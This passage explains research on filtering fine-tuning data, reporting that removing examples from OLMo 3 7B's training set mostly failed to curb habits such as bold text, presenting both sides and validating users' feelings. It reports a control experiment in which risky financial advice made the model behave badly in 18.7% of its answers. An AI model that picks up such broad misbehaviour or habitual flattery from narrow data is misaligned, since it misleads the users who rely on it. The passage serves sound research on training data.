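Filtering only the fine-tuning data would take much less compute, but in a 2026 post, Rosser and Lee report that this mostly failed for behaviours. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 25,000 examples and identified seven behaviours that had become more common, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to score each example's likely contribution to each behaviour, then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and repeated the training.

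For every behaviour except refusal, removing selected examples generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples described feelings or concerns as valid, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model do so less often. Deleting all the bold markers from the examples did not reduce the model's use of bold. A model trained only on programming problems still developed most of the behaviours.

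The scoring methods themselves can work. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the full mix behaved badly in 18.7% of its answers. This fell to 13.9% when they removed half the data at random, and to zero when they used a judge model to choose what to remove.

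They suspect that fine-tuning mostly elicited behaviours that OLMo had already learned. The last part of its pretraining included conversations with an assistant, so any fine-tuning that makes the model act like an assistant may bring out the whole set of habits. Refusal fits this explanation because it did not appear after training on programming alone, so it had to come from particular examples. The habit of validating feelings fits less well, because it also seemed partly new but filtering did not remove it.

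If this is right, the result doesn't contradict the success of filtering in pretraining. Rathi and Radford removed medical text before the model had learned any medicine, whereas Rosser and Lee removed examples of habits the model already had. The target also matters, because a habit such as presenting both sides can come from text on any subject, while knowledge of medicine comes mainly from medical text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Removing the products from a fine-tuning set would therefore probably achieve little if the model had learned to multiply in pretraining.

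Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the experiment with an earlier version of OLMo that had not yet been trained on the assistant conversations. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, as expected if OLMo had learned the habits from those conversations. Their experiments used about 1% of OLMo's fine-tuning data and trained only a LoRA correction, so full fine-tuning might teach more behaviours that a filter could remove.
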